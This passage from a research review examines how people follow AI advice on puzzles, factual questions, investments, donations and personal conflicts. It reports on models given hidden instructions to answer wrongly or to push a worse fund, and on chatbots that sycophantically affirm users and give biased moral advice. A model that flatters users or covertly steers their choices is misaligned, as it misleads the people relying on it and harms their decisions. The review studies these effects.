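P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than the person the AI can be before solving the problem alone is worth the effort. Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the person values avoiding the effort at 10p. If the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 50p, solving the problem raises the expected payoff by 10% of 50p, or 5p. That is less than 10p, so it makes sense to accept the AI's answer. If they add up to £5, solving the problem raises the expected payoff by 50p, so the person should solve it.

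On this account, overreliance should shrink as the stakes grow, the reverse of what Alessa's remark about high-stakes settings might suggest. But the formula assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. Someone who wrongly believes the AI is right 95% of the time, and puts their own accuracy at 80%, should accept its answer whatever the stakes. More money gives people a reason to try harder, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about the AI unless their effort uncovers the mistake.

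### Reasoning puzzles with an AI that is secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a total of 1,372 people puzzles from the reflection test, the one task on which the Nairobi students did better when more money was at stake. Most participants could chat with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

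The researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means handing over part of a task but still thinking about the result, as a driver might with satellite navigation. Cognitive surrender is also meant to be broader than automation bias, since it describes a habit of letting the system do the thinking rather than a particular kind of error.

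In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles each. Those without AI got 45.8% right, while those with AI got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. People with AI opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

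The 79.8% is a poor measure of the AI's influence, because the wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 for the price of the ball, and then saw the AI give the same answer, would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points across all puzzles with a faulty AI, is a better measure because people without AI made the same mistakes. If the AI affected only people who opened the chat, their accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

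In the third experiment, 450 people recruited online took part with or without an incentive. Those with the incentive earned $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also answered one puzzle without AI.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
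| Followed correct advice, after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still followed most of the wrong advice they saw. Among those who used the AI for at least two puzzles, accuracy was 84.8% when the AI was right and 40.6% when it was wrong, a gap of about 44 points, compared with about 50 points among regular users without the incentive. If each mistake did much more harm, total harm would still rise despite a reduction of this size.

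Pay and feedback improved people's accuracy even without AI, by 22 points (last row of the table), so some of the improvement on puzzles with a faulty AI would have happened anyway. Accuracy was lower with the faulty AI than without AI by about 12 points in the group without pay and feedback, and by about 19 points in the group with them. The difference between these losses could easily be due to chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss.

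It is also impossible to tell how much of the change came from the money, because immediate feedback shows people that the AI makes mistakes, and that alone would make many of them more careful. Patients and investors rarely get such feedback and may never learn whether the advice was wrong.

Important decisions are often hurried too. The second experiment tested a 30-second limit, which hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice after opening the chat (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). But among regular users, the limit lowered accuracy on puzzles with a faulty AI from 20.4% to 12.1%. People who doubted the AI had less chance of finding the right answer themselves under time pressure.

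### A bonus without feedback

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Google DeepMind in which people judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they made at least six ratings and got at least 80% right, but they did not learn whether each rating was correct.

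The analysis covered sentences for which the fact-checker gave low-confidence verdicts, only 60.5% of which were right. When the verdict was wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, but did not similarly improve the accuracy of people who saw the verdict. Their odds of a correct rating were a little under half those of people working alone without the bonus, and about a third with it. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the incentive helped people working alone, but the AI's mistakes hurt performance at least as much as they did without it.

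This test had weaknesses. The assisted raters with a bonus did the task a week after those without one, and an all-or-nothing bonus does little to motivate someone who feels sure of passing or failing. Jain and colleagues also note that Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that a larger reward reduced overreliance, so the evidence on pay alone is mixed.

Changing what the fact-checker displayed worked better than paying people. When it showed only search results and quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, raters judging the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong were not significantly less accurate than people working alone, with or without the bonus. Raters had to form their own judgement, and the evidence shown helped them do it.

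### Saying "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who doubted the AI still had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can often put off a decision or admit that they don't know, which may be the best response to doubtful advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people.

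Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment participants could query it live, and in the rest they saw one of three answers it had given earlier.

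When participants could consult the AI, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". In Study 1a, the share of questions they left unanswered fell from 36% to 6%. In Study 1b, which repeated the test with the saved answers, it fell from 44% to 3%. Across the later experiments, participants who earned nothing for accuracy got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 in Study 2, the only one to measure it.

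The 9.2% is close to what people would have scored by copying every suggestion. One of the three saved answers about the colour of a turtle was "green" and one about the uniform mentioned white, and the researchers accepted both colours as correct. Copying would therefore have given a score of between about 6% and 11%, depending on how they marked the uniform answer. People without AI got more than a quarter of the questions right, so some of those with AI must have given up a correct answer for a wrong one.

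Studies 2 to 4 added money for half of the participants, who earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They read this rule once at the start in Study 2 and saw a reminder with every question in Studies 3 and 4. Participants chose whether to ask for advice in Studies 2 and 3, but in Study 4 it appeared automatically. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without money and then with money. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and "I don't know" answers.

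| Experiment | Unanswered | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 17 → 21 | 28 → 33 | 55 → 46 |
| Study 2, AI | 1 → 2 | 10 → 17 | 89 → 81 |
| Study 3, no AI | 32 → 41 | 28 → 27 | 40 → 32 |
| Study 3, AI | 2 → 8 | 11 → 16 | 88 → 76 |
| Study 4, no AI | 35 → 39 | 27 → 27 | 38 → 34 |
| Study 4, AI | 1 → 7 | 7 → 14 | 92 → 79 |

With money at stake, participants asked for advice somewhat less often. In Study 2 the average fell from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions, and in Study 3 from 5.3 to 4.5. They also got more answers right when AI was available. Asking less often can't fully explain this, because accuracy doubled in Study 4, where everyone saw the advice. People must have rejected more of it. Some may also have looked up the answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. Earlier research also found that people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable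 for their decisions.

The researchers predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. The difference between money's effect with and without AI was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, for example, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. Measured as a ratio, money had a larger effect with AI, because the share more than quadrupled from a very low level. AI reduced "I don't know" answers by about as many points with money as without.

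The share of wrong answers measures the harm more directly. In the three experiments, access to AI raised that share by 34, 47 and 53 percentage points without money, and by 35, 44 and 45 points with money. Stakes of a few cents therefore reduced the harm slightly in the second and third experiments and not at all in the first. Under the payment rule, someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing, while the average participant in Study 3 lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

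Confidence helps to explain why the money had so little effect. If p is the probability of being right, the expected payment for answering is:

$0.10 × p − $0.10 × (1 − p) = $0.10 × (2p − 1)

The expected payoff from answering is positive whenever p is above 50%. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was reasonable given what they believed, but they were mistaken to believe the advice. Raising both amounts to $1,000 would leave the threshold at 50% but give people a much better reason to check the advice.

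The threshold for answering does rise when a wrong answer loses more money than a right one earns. If participants gained $0.10 for a correct answer but lost $1 for a wrong one, they could expect to profit from answering only if they were more than 91% confident, well above the average confidence that people with AI reported. Many serious decisions are unequal in this way. For example, acting on a wrong diagnosis can be much worse than waiting for another test. Marcoccia and colleagues tested only equal gains and losses, and stakes might bring back many more "I don't know" answers if the losses were larger.

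### Paying people to think for themselves

These experiments rewarded correct answers whether participants worked them out themselves or took them from the AI. Holstein and colleagues tested rewards for solving problems without the AI. They asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or classify the image themselves.

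One group earned £0.06 per correct answer. Another earned £0.03 per correct answer, plus £0.03 for each image they classified correctly themselves. The last group earned £0.03 per correct answer, plus £0.06 for each image they classified correctly themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The money rewarded different things in each group, but the maximum payment was £1.80 for everyone.

| | Ordinary reward | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
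|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but barely changed overall accuracy. Some of the reduction was only apparent, because participants who were offered a bonus on every image often chose to classify an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer, earning extra money for agreeing with it. Both bonuses also led people to reject the AI's answers more often on images where it was better than they were.

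The bonus for images on which the AI was unsure seems more promising, because accuracy rose by 7 points where people tend to do better than the AI. However, the reported statistics make the gains look more certain than they are. For the one-point improvement in overall accuracy, the paper gives a standardised difference of 0.09 and a t-statistic of about 5. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size should produce a t-statistic of about 0.5, so the improvement could be due to chance. By the same calculation, so could the 7-point gain, but the fall in reliance is far too large to be due to chance.

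The experiment shows that a measure of reliance can improve greatly while decisions stay about as good as before. An employer who rewards staff for overruling an AI may get more overruling but not better decisions.

### Whether following the AI was a mistake

People who follow an AI may be acting on experience. If a chatbot has answered most of someone's questions correctly, following it on others is sensible, even though this will sometimes lead to mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

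In the first experiment, accurate AI advice raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points and faulty advice lowered it by 14. The AI was wrong half the time, yet people who used it averaged 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without AI. In the third experiment, this advantage disappeared among people who received pay and feedback, who got 63% right with AI and 64% without. They had become good enough at the puzzles that such an unreliable AI no longer helped them, though a more accurate one probably would have.

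Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to rule out this defence. They argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, so the tool may well have seemed reliable to them. Their answers show that they misjudged it on these questions, which is still a real danger, but not that they would have done better in general by ignoring AI. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the advice is usually correct.

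The choice of questions also affects how far the figures apply to current assistants. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got the one about the character's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show what people do with a confident wrong answer, but provide little evidence of how often they will get one. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but people may be less inclined to check them because checking rarely finds an error.

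The sums were small as well. Participants in the film experiments could gain or lose at most $0.60 over six questions, and Shaw and Nave offered $0.20 per puzzle and a chance of $20. None of the experiments with AI offered anything near the month's income that Enke and colleagues offered in Nairobi. Larger sums might reduce overreliance further, particularly when people can check an answer for themselves, as they can with the price of the ball. But someone who has forgotten the colour of a turtle in an animated film can't work it out by thinking harder. They would need to look for another source, and these experiments did not measure how often people do that.

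## Investing and donating with real money

Unlike a quiz question, a decision about how much to invest or how much of a prize to give away may have no correct answer, because the best choice depends partly on how much risk people can bear or how generous they want to be. In several experiments on such decisions, participants kept or lost money depending on what they chose, and the results were mixed. AI advice changed people's investments at least as much as human advice did, but discussing a donation with a chatbot made no measurable difference to how much people gave.

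### Investment advice from a human or an AI

In November 2026 Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the research, describes the procedure. Participants said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied an investment, chose a provisional amount to put in, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and chose a final amount. They could win or lose real money. Human and AI advisers influenced the final amounts about equally.

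*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster, reports the size of the shift in two experiments with 138 and 578 people, probably the first two of the three. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so someone who planned to invest £40 and heard a recommendation of £60 would typically end up investing about £48.60. Bailey and colleagues found a similar average, 0.39, for advice in general.

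Participants preferred human advisers only mildly, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), so most had little aversion to AI. Those with strong preferences, however, took more advice from the kind of adviser they favored. Antipov's conclusion that even opponents of AI follow its advice about as much as a person's is therefore too broad, at least for the people who objected most.

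One of the three experiments also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice. They did not test whether the advice was good, so a weight of 0.43 could be too high or too low. Neither the poster nor Antipov's report gives the size of the payments.

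*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a similar gap between preference and behaviour in three experiments with 1,176 participants and money at stake. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, yet most picked the professional when they could choose. Asking people which adviser they want is therefore a poor way to predict how much an AI's advice will influence them once they have read it.

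Banks often respond to customers' doubts about AI advice by keeping a human adviser involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a savings bank's customers, attributes the benefit of doing so mostly to the emotional appeal of having a person there. If that is right, a human adviser may make customers more comfortable with an AI's advice without protecting them from its mistakes.

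### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

To show that advice has harmed someone, an experiment needs a choice that is wrong however much risk the person is willing to take. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

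According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the experiment had 3,700 participants, and the misleading chatbot cut the share of correct choices from 64% to 34%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If the chatbot only turned correct choices into wrong ones, and never the reverse, it misled nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly (30 of 64). By the same reasoning, the helpful chatbot corrected more than half of those who would otherwise have been wrong (at least 20 of 36). People were therefore about as open to good advice as to bad, and bad advice changed the share of correct choices more mainly because most people were right to begin with.

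The chatbot influenced people just as strongly when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

The 30-point fall is about as large as the 32-point gap in the San Diego shopping experiment, even though the investors' choice had a right answer. But Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot promote the worse fund on purpose. Their result shows what a dishonest seller could achieve with a chatbot, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would steer someone wrong.

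### Leanings in ordinary financial advice

Language models can also favor certain investments without being instructed to. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a comparison of nine models with 190 professional advisers. All of them chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended more cautious portfolios than the professionals did, which could lower clients' returns while doing little to reduce long-term volatility. The professionals were also biased, and tended to project their own investment preferences onto the clients.

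That comparison involved no real clients, so it doesn't show how much a model's bias changes the way people invest their savings. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured this with 400 South Korean employees who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio, and could then revise their choice. They earned a bonus based on their portfolio's performance.

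The researchers gave two OpenAI models the same information about the products. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio concentrated in a few products, and GPT-4o a more cautious and diversified one. Each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random. Choi, Kim and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a line from 0 (the cautious recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one) and calculated:

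pass-through = average position of people shown the aggressive portfolio − average position of people shown the cautious one

The pass-through was 0.37, meaning that about 37% of the difference between the two models' advice ended up in people's portfolios. The result would be the same if, for example, the two groups had ended up at 0.60 and 0.23. Unlike the weight of advice, this measure remains meaningful when a recommendation is close to someone's first choice.

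After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards it, covering about half the distance. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

People shown the aggressive portfolio took on more risk and could expect higher returns, but the groups' Sharpe ratios (expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility) did not detectably differ, so neither portfolio was clearly a mistake. The result is still evidence of an induced bias. Random assignment means the two groups wanted the same amount of risk on average, yet they ended up with different amounts, so at least one group must have moved away from what its members wanted. The experiment took place in spring 2024 with models that are now old, but customers today still rarely know how another model would have answered.

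A model's leaning can also correct an investor's bias. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied trading records from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024, and compared customers who started using the assistant at different times. Adopting it raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points, which made portfolios more diversified. The expected return that investors lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified. If those are annual figures, the average gain is worth $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio.

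These were real savings, and probably far larger sums than any of the experiments offered. But investors chose when to start using the assistant, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just resolved to sort out their finances might start using the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week. In that case, some of the improvement would have happened without AI.

### Conversations about a donation

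Of the 572 participants in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, 423 decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, and the rest acted as human advisers. The chatbot was ChatGPT-5.5. People who received advice named a provisional amount before the conversation, while those without advice decided only once.

| | Chatbot | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
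| 95% confidence interval | £21.90 to £29.70 | £24.50 to £32.20 | £26.20 to £34.50 |
| Adviser's rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Adviser's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Adviser's sycophancy (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |

Participants were right that the chatbot was sycophantic. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. Participants who rated their adviser as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as less manipulative, which suggests they didn't mind the sycophancy.

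None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, but a modest effect is still possible. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people without advice. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more, so the chatbot might have cut donations by a third or had no effect. The interval for the difference between the chatbot and a human adviser runs from about £7.90 less to £2.90 more with the chatbot.

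Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They found weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect compared with no advice, since the data were 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The evidence that chatbots and humans have the same effect was stronger, with the data 5.2 times as likely if the effects were the same as if they differed.

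The human advisers were an imperfect comparison because only 64% of the people who talked to one believed it was a person. Leaving out the doubters did not change the result for donations. Each person also had less than £97 at stake. If there was one prize for all 423 people, the average was 23p each.

### Tests of higher financial stakes

None of these experiments varied how much money people could lose. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compared higher and lower stakes, defined as how large and long-lasting the financial consequences would be, but only for fictional people. It asked 285 American adults to rate advice given to these people in eight situations, such as choosing travel insurance, paying off credit card debt or holding too much of one stock. Participants received $3 for completing the survey and had nothing to gain or lose from the advice.

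The researchers tested whether the stakes changed what people based their trust on. With concern about safety as an example, the test can be written in simplified form as:

trust = a + b × concern + c × stakes + d × (concern × stakes)

Here c shows whether people trust advice less when more is at stake, and d shows whether the same amount of concern reduces trust more when more is at stake, an effect called moderation. Kapadia and colleagues found no significant moderation by stakes, for trust or for intended reliance, after correcting for the number of tests. People seemed to weigh the advice's clarity, safety and apparent expertise similarly for large and small decisions.

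The stakes still had an effect. In the high-stakes stories, people were more concerned that the advice was harmful or misleading, by 0.44 standard deviations. They also reported slightly less trust (0.11 standard deviations) and less willingness to follow the advice (0.16). These last two differences almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's opinions of the advice, which suggests that higher stakes made the advice look riskier and that trust fell as a result.

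Both findings depend on comparing four high-stakes stories with four low-stakes ones. The stories also differed in subject, and four of each is too few to separate the effect of subject from the effect of stakes. For example, someone might distrust advice about a concentrated stock holding because it is about stocks rather than because the stakes are high.

The wording of the advice also mattered. The researchers wrote three versions of each recommendation, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. When people ranked the versions, 47% put the planner's style first and 24% the AI's. Only 7% said the displayed source had influenced them. This is close to a pure framing effect, although for five of the eight stories, independent readers found that some versions included extra information that could be important. A company could therefore make an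 AI's advice more persuasive by having it write like a planner.

In a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, Corin Roberts varied the stakes of investment decisions among 384 people and found no effect on how much weight they gave AI advice. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people were more receptive to AI advice when the stakes were low. The evidence is thin, but none of it suggests people defer to AI more when more money is at stake.

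### Why the results differ

AI advice may have more effect when people have no firm view of their own. Few people have one on how to divide money among eleven pension products, and in the pension experiment they moved a good part of the way towards the AI's portfolio. Most people know roughly how generous they want to be, and the donation experiment found no clear effect. The amount people named before the conversation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. Another possible explanation is that people follow AI advice on matters of fact but resist it on matters of value. That fits the donation experiment and the fund experiment, which had a right answer and produced a large effect, but not the pension experiment, because how much risk to take is partly a matter of taste.

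Whether the adviser pushes in a fixed direction matters more than whether it holds a conversation or gives a single recommendation. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund was persuasive in conversation, and it had one product to promote. The pension recommendation was also the same whatever the participant had chosen. In the donation experiment, the chatbot adapted to each person and usually approved of their plan, which gave them little reason to change it. One-sided advice can affect moral decisions too. In an earlier experiment cited by Maier and colleagues, advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI.

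The donation result may not even conflict with the investment results. When the chatbot suggested a sum, which it did in 64% of conversations, the average was £36.70, only £6.30 above what people gave without advice. If people had moved 43% of the way towards that figure, as Musso's investors did, donations would have risen by:

0.64 × 0.43 × £6.30 ≈ £1.70

The experiment could detect only differences larger than about £5.70 from the group without advice. People could have followed the chatbot's suggestions as closely as the investors followed theirs, and the result still might not have been significant.

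How much trust appears to matter also depends on what researchers measure. In the survey by Kapadia and colleagues, trust was the strongest predictor of whether people said they would follow the advice. Musso and Kappes recorded what people did with their money and found that low trust in AI did not reduce its influence. The survey measured trust in a specific piece of advice, while Musso and Kappes measured trust in AI generally, which may explain part of the difference. But the survey respondents also had no money at stake, and they rated trust and intended reliance on the same page, about the same text, so someone who liked the advice would probably give both a high score.

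## Personal and moral advice

People also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner, quit a job or report an employer. These decisions can change a person's life, and nobody can look up the right answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot and found that in about 6% of them people asked what they should do in their own lives. Most of those requests were about health, careers, relationships or money.

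Researchers can identify a biased adviser even without knowing the right answers. They can reword a dilemma without changing the facts and see whether the advice changes, or compare the advice with the judgement of independent people.

### Rewording the same dilemma

Suppose someone asks an adviser "Should I report my employer?" and later asks "Should I keep quiet about my employer?" An adviser who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, whether or not reporting is right.

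Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave language models dilemmas about subjects such as whistleblowing and medically assisted suicide. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models tended to answer "no" even when a question was reworded so that "yes" gave the same advice. They also preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction more leniently than equal harm caused by action. The contradictory answers are stronger evidence of bias than the preference for inaction, because an adviser with incomplete information may have good reason to recommend against a drastic step.

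In October 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo reported a similar bias towards existing policies. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of making wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which reduces their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 replies from six chatbots. The chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Whatever the right policies are, the wording must therefore have changed the advice in at least 36% of the paired dilemmas.

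Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, since change is disruptive and people may have planned around the current rules. The chatbots also showed no strong status quo bias when recommending recipes or home heating, so the bias doesn't extend to all advice.

Both studies measured bias in models, not users, so they do not by themselves show that anyone adopts the bias. But someone with a real dilemma usually describes it only one way, and so never sees the contradictory answer that would reveal the bias.

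### Comparing the advice with human judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared 11 models with people. It used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post in the sample, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one case quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

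The forum test can't separate sycophancy from poor judgement. Voters had judged every writer in the sample to be in the wrong, so any mistake by a model counted as siding with the user. A model that decided by tossing a coin would side with the user 50% of the time. The comparison on 3,027 general requests for advice is more informative because it sets the models against people, who endorsed the user's action in 39% of their replies. The models endorsed it far more often.

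Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in summary that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure matches the average of the percentage-point gaps for general advice (48), the forum posts (51) and statements about harmful acts (47), so it also appears to be in percentage points, not a relative increase.

### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns from these choices to score replies, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score well. If people pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, the agreeable reply gets a slightly higher score. A chatbot that fully maximised the score would then choose the agreeable reply every time, even though the raters preferred it only slightly.

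Users seem to prefer sycophantic replies. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

A sycophantic chatbot can strengthen confirmation bias without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a biased choice of evidence, in which the chatbot offers examples that fit the user's theory instead of examples typical of the world. Suppose a hidden rule allows any even number from 1 to 100, and someone guesses that it allows only multiples of 4. There are 50 even numbers but only 25 multiples of 4, so any given multiple of 4 is twice as likely to appear if the guess is right. If a chatbot offers five multiples of 4 and the person takes them for random examples, the odds in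 favour of the wrong guess rise by a factor of:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Five numbers drawn at random from those that fit the true rule would have about a 97% chance of including one that refutes the guess. The person in this example reasons correctly from the evidence but becomes more confident in a false guess because they don't know how the chatbot chose the examples. The same could happen to someone who asks a chatbot why their partner is being unreasonable and gets a list of true but one-sided observations.

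### Arguments with other people

People say they often follow chatbots' personal advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported acting on advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, though Landes and colleagues found that few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Anthropic cites research by the UK AI Security Institute that found people were very likely to follow AI guidance in low- and high-stakes situations. Biased advice is more dangerous when people are likely to follow it, but these findings don't show how much the bias changes what people do.

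Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict that Reddit voters had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. The table shows how far the sycophantic version shifted answers on a 1-to-7 scale.

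| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human-like the reply sounded | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement, which matches what Musso and Kappes found for investment advice.

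According to an October 2025 preprint that covered only two of the experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose relatively low-stakes conflicts for the live chats to spare participants distress. The effects were smallest in those chats, where people had a real relationship to think about, but the chats differed from the other experiments in too many ways to show that personal stakes reduce the effect. It is unclear how many participants in the live chats were wrong to feel more justified, because no independent judge had assessed their conflicts.

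None of the three experiments had a neutral adviser, so some of the gap may have come from critical replies making people reconsider. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests much of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the critical replies. However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot may also leave people surer of themselves than they should be.

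Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The topics included questionable plans, such as ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the other two. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

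### Political opinions and overconfidence

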